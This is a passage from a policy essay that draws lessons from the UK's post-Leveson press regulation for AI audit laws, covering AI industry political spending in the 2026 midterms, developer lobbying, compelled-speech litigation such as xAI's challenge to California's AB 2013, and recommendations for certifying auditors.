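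The reforms began with strong support. David Cameron announced the inquiry in July 2011, six days after a report that journalists had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a missing schoolgirl. When Leveson reported 16 months later, 58% of people in a YouGov poll supported his recommendations. But section 40 could not apply until the Press Recognition Panel had recognised a regulator. It did so in October 2016, more than five years after the Dowler story, and by then the crisis had faded.

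The same thing had happened before. Street and colleagues count six major inquiries into the press between 1945 and Leveson. They also count 22 bills on press regulation from individual MPs between 1952 and 2008, none of which directly changed how the press was regulated. In 1993 an official review by Sir David Calcutt called for regulation by statute, and two years later the government decided to do nothing.

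Former prime ministers John Major and Tony Blair gave the most direct evidence of press power when they told the Leveson Inquiry that they had feared antagonising newspapers. Several papers also formed the Free Speech Network to coordinate opposition to Leveson's plan.

Street and colleagues also point to the parties' election manifestos. Between 1945 and 2010, the only winning manifesto to mention press regulation was the Conservatives' in 1992, which merely promised to monitor the existing system. This is weaker evidence of fear, because parties also leave out subjects that few voters care about, and people can tell a pollster they support Leveson without voting on that basis.

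Party interest probably mattered too. The Conservatives made their promises to repeal section 40 at elections, when parties have a reason to please newspapers. But Cameron had objected to a press law on principle from the start, so the promises were not necessarily cynical.

A lack of monitoring does not explain this case well, though those who blame the inquiry system argue that nobody has the job of checking whether a government acts on an inquiry's recommendations. The Press Recognition Panel already draws attention to the missing publishers in its annual reports, and ministers have still not acted. Victims have also kept up the pressure. Street and colleagues' shorter article, *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry’s Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?*, describes a letter to the government in December 2025 calling for regulation along the lines Leveson proposed. Its 30 signatories included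 Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine disappeared in 2007.

Newspapers could not stop Parliament from passing section 40 in 2013, but they did not need to, because ministers could please them afterwards by not bringing it into force. An industry probably has most influence when officials can give it what it wants by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act would give the official who licenses IVOs a similar opportunity.

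### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies don't own newspapers, so they have to pay for much of their political influence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the November 2026 midterm elections. The centre campaigns for limits on such spending, and its total combines money from two camps that disagree about regulation.

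Most of the election spending went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

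The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model, in which a super PAC builds a huge fund, attacks candidates who support regulation and rewards friendly ones in both parties. Its main target in 2026 was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

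Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Other politicians may have learned that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but they had little reason to conclude that voters would punish them for it. The governor of Illinois signed the audit law the following month.

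The industry had less success in November. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone on closely contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

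The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs did badly too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that about half of the $154.5 million spent by Fairshake, the largest network, backed losing candidates. White argues that much of these groups' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this fear should now be weaker.

The results are still poor evidence that voters would defend an audit requirement. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. A legislator could win those voters by opposing a data centre, then remove an audit clause from a bill without losing their support.

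Developers may not need to threaten politicians. Legislators in California and New York removed audit requirements from their frontier AI laws in 2025, before the super PACs had campaigned in the midterms. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflected what companies already did became law. Illinois is a partial exception, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its audit requirement.

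Companies are also spending more on lobbying. The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter.

These totals do not show what the companies asked for. Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. By June it was calling for compulsory evaluations. The big British publishers never faced an opponent like this in their own industry. Even the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, which broke with the other publishers in 2013, did not spend millions to help politicians who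 supported a recognised regulator.

### Why developers are harder to check

A newspaper's errors usually appear in print, where the people concerned can see them and complain. Phone hacking went on for years because it was secret, until persistent reporting by journalists, especially at the *Guardian*, exposed it. A model's dangerous abilities are more like phone hacking than an inaccurate article. Outsiders may learn of them only after someone has used them to cause harm, so an AI scheme that waited for complaints would often act too late.

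Auditors need access to models and records that only the developer can provide. Impress can read a member's article without asking permission, but METR could study OpenAI's agents only through the records OpenAI chose to show it. If the law does not guarantee access, a developer can obstruct a certified auditor and still remain a member of the scheme.

Few people have much experience of this work. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Developers may test more now, but a certifier would still have to recruit from a small group.

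The press criteria have lasted for more than a decade because accuracy and privacy still mean much the same as they did in 2013. AI rules, including those on who needs an audit, go out of date faster. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators were probably responding to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The legislators later removed the provision.

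The Illinois threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations may become outdated too. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that level in May 2026, from OpenAI and xAI. Developers rarely publish these totals, so there were probably more. A company whose most dangerous model needed less computing would not have to be audited, however much it earned.

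Developers also have more choice than newspapers about where they do business. A British national newspaper can hardly leave its British readers, whereas a developer can withhold a model from a country whose rules it dislikes. Giving up a large market is expensive, so American developers are more likely to seek a weak federal law that overrides strict state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state rules as an aim of the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

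### Compelled speech in American courts

British publishers used freedom of speech mainly as a political argument against the Charter, but American developers could use it to ask a court to strike down an audit law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too.

How closely a judge examines such a law depends on what it makes a company say. Judges are usually strictest when the government compels someone to express an opinion. They are more lenient about commercial speech. One of the two main tests for commercial speech, from the Supreme Court case *Central Hudson*, requires the government to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

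The *Zauderer* test is easier to meet. It lets the government require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, courts uphold most disclosure laws once they apply *Zauderer*, so the choice of test can decide the case.

A current case about AI involves AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. The summaries must cover matters such as when the developer collected the data and whether they include personal information. xAI, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal judge to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the judge thought the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. The appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard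 xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

On 9 November the Ninth Circuit found that California's climate disclosure laws are likely unconstitutional in requiring companies to report climate-related risks and indirect emissions, such as those of their suppliers, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can still make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy.

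Neither case is about audits, and the climate ruling is not final. But that ruling suggests that audit laws would be safest if they required developers to disclose facts about their own conduct, such as whether they ran the tests they promised. Those facts are much like a company's own emissions. A developer's forecast of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports that the court blocked.

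The Illinois audit falls mostly on the safer side of that line, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, because it makes companies disclose information without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. A federal court in Illinois would also not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

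The Illinois law's publication requirement looks more vulnerable. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers must publish high-level summaries of audit findings on their own websites. A developer that disagreed with its auditor could object that the state was forcing it to publish criticism it believed to be false. Legislators could reduce this risk by having the auditor or certifier publish the findings in its own name and letting the developer reply. A requirement to let the auditor in should be easier to defend, because an inspection does not make the developer express a view.

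A licensing law could also restrict speech if it stopped unlicensed researchers from testing models and publishing what they found. That would come much closer to licensing newspapers, and it would silence some of the people most likely to notice a bad audit. A registration law like California's AB 1405 should therefore make clear that it covers audits for clients, not independent research.

### Lessons for an AI scheme

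Some lessons from the press scheme apply to AI with little change:

- **Start the incentive automatically.** Officials should not be able to block it by doing nothing.
- **Act while people are paying attention.** By the time Impress won recognition, politicians had much less reason to resist the newspapers.
- **Name the credential in the law.** Otherwise developers can set up their own body and claim that its approval is just as good.
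- **Do not rely on reports alone.** The law should also oblige somebody to respond to them.

Others need adapting:

- **Make joining voluntary for auditors only.** An auditor can decide whether to seek certification, but the law should require large developers to hire one that has it.
- **Inspect without waiting for complaints.** Auditors need a legal right to see models and records before anyone is harmed.
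- **Fix the rules on independence and let the methods change.** A two-thirds vote suits rules about appointments but would leave auditors using outdated tests.
- **Publish findings in the auditor's name.** This keeps the public informed and makes a compelled-speech challenge less likely to succeed.

Some features of the press case do not carry over:

- **The tradition against licensing.** Certifying an auditor does not give the state control over what people may publish, provided that independent researchers remain free to test models.
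- **A largely united industry.** Leading developers disagree about regulation and have funded opposing political groups, so legislators can find allies among them.
- **Success measured by the number of members.** A scheme that covered 95% of AI companies could still miss the one with the most dangerous model.
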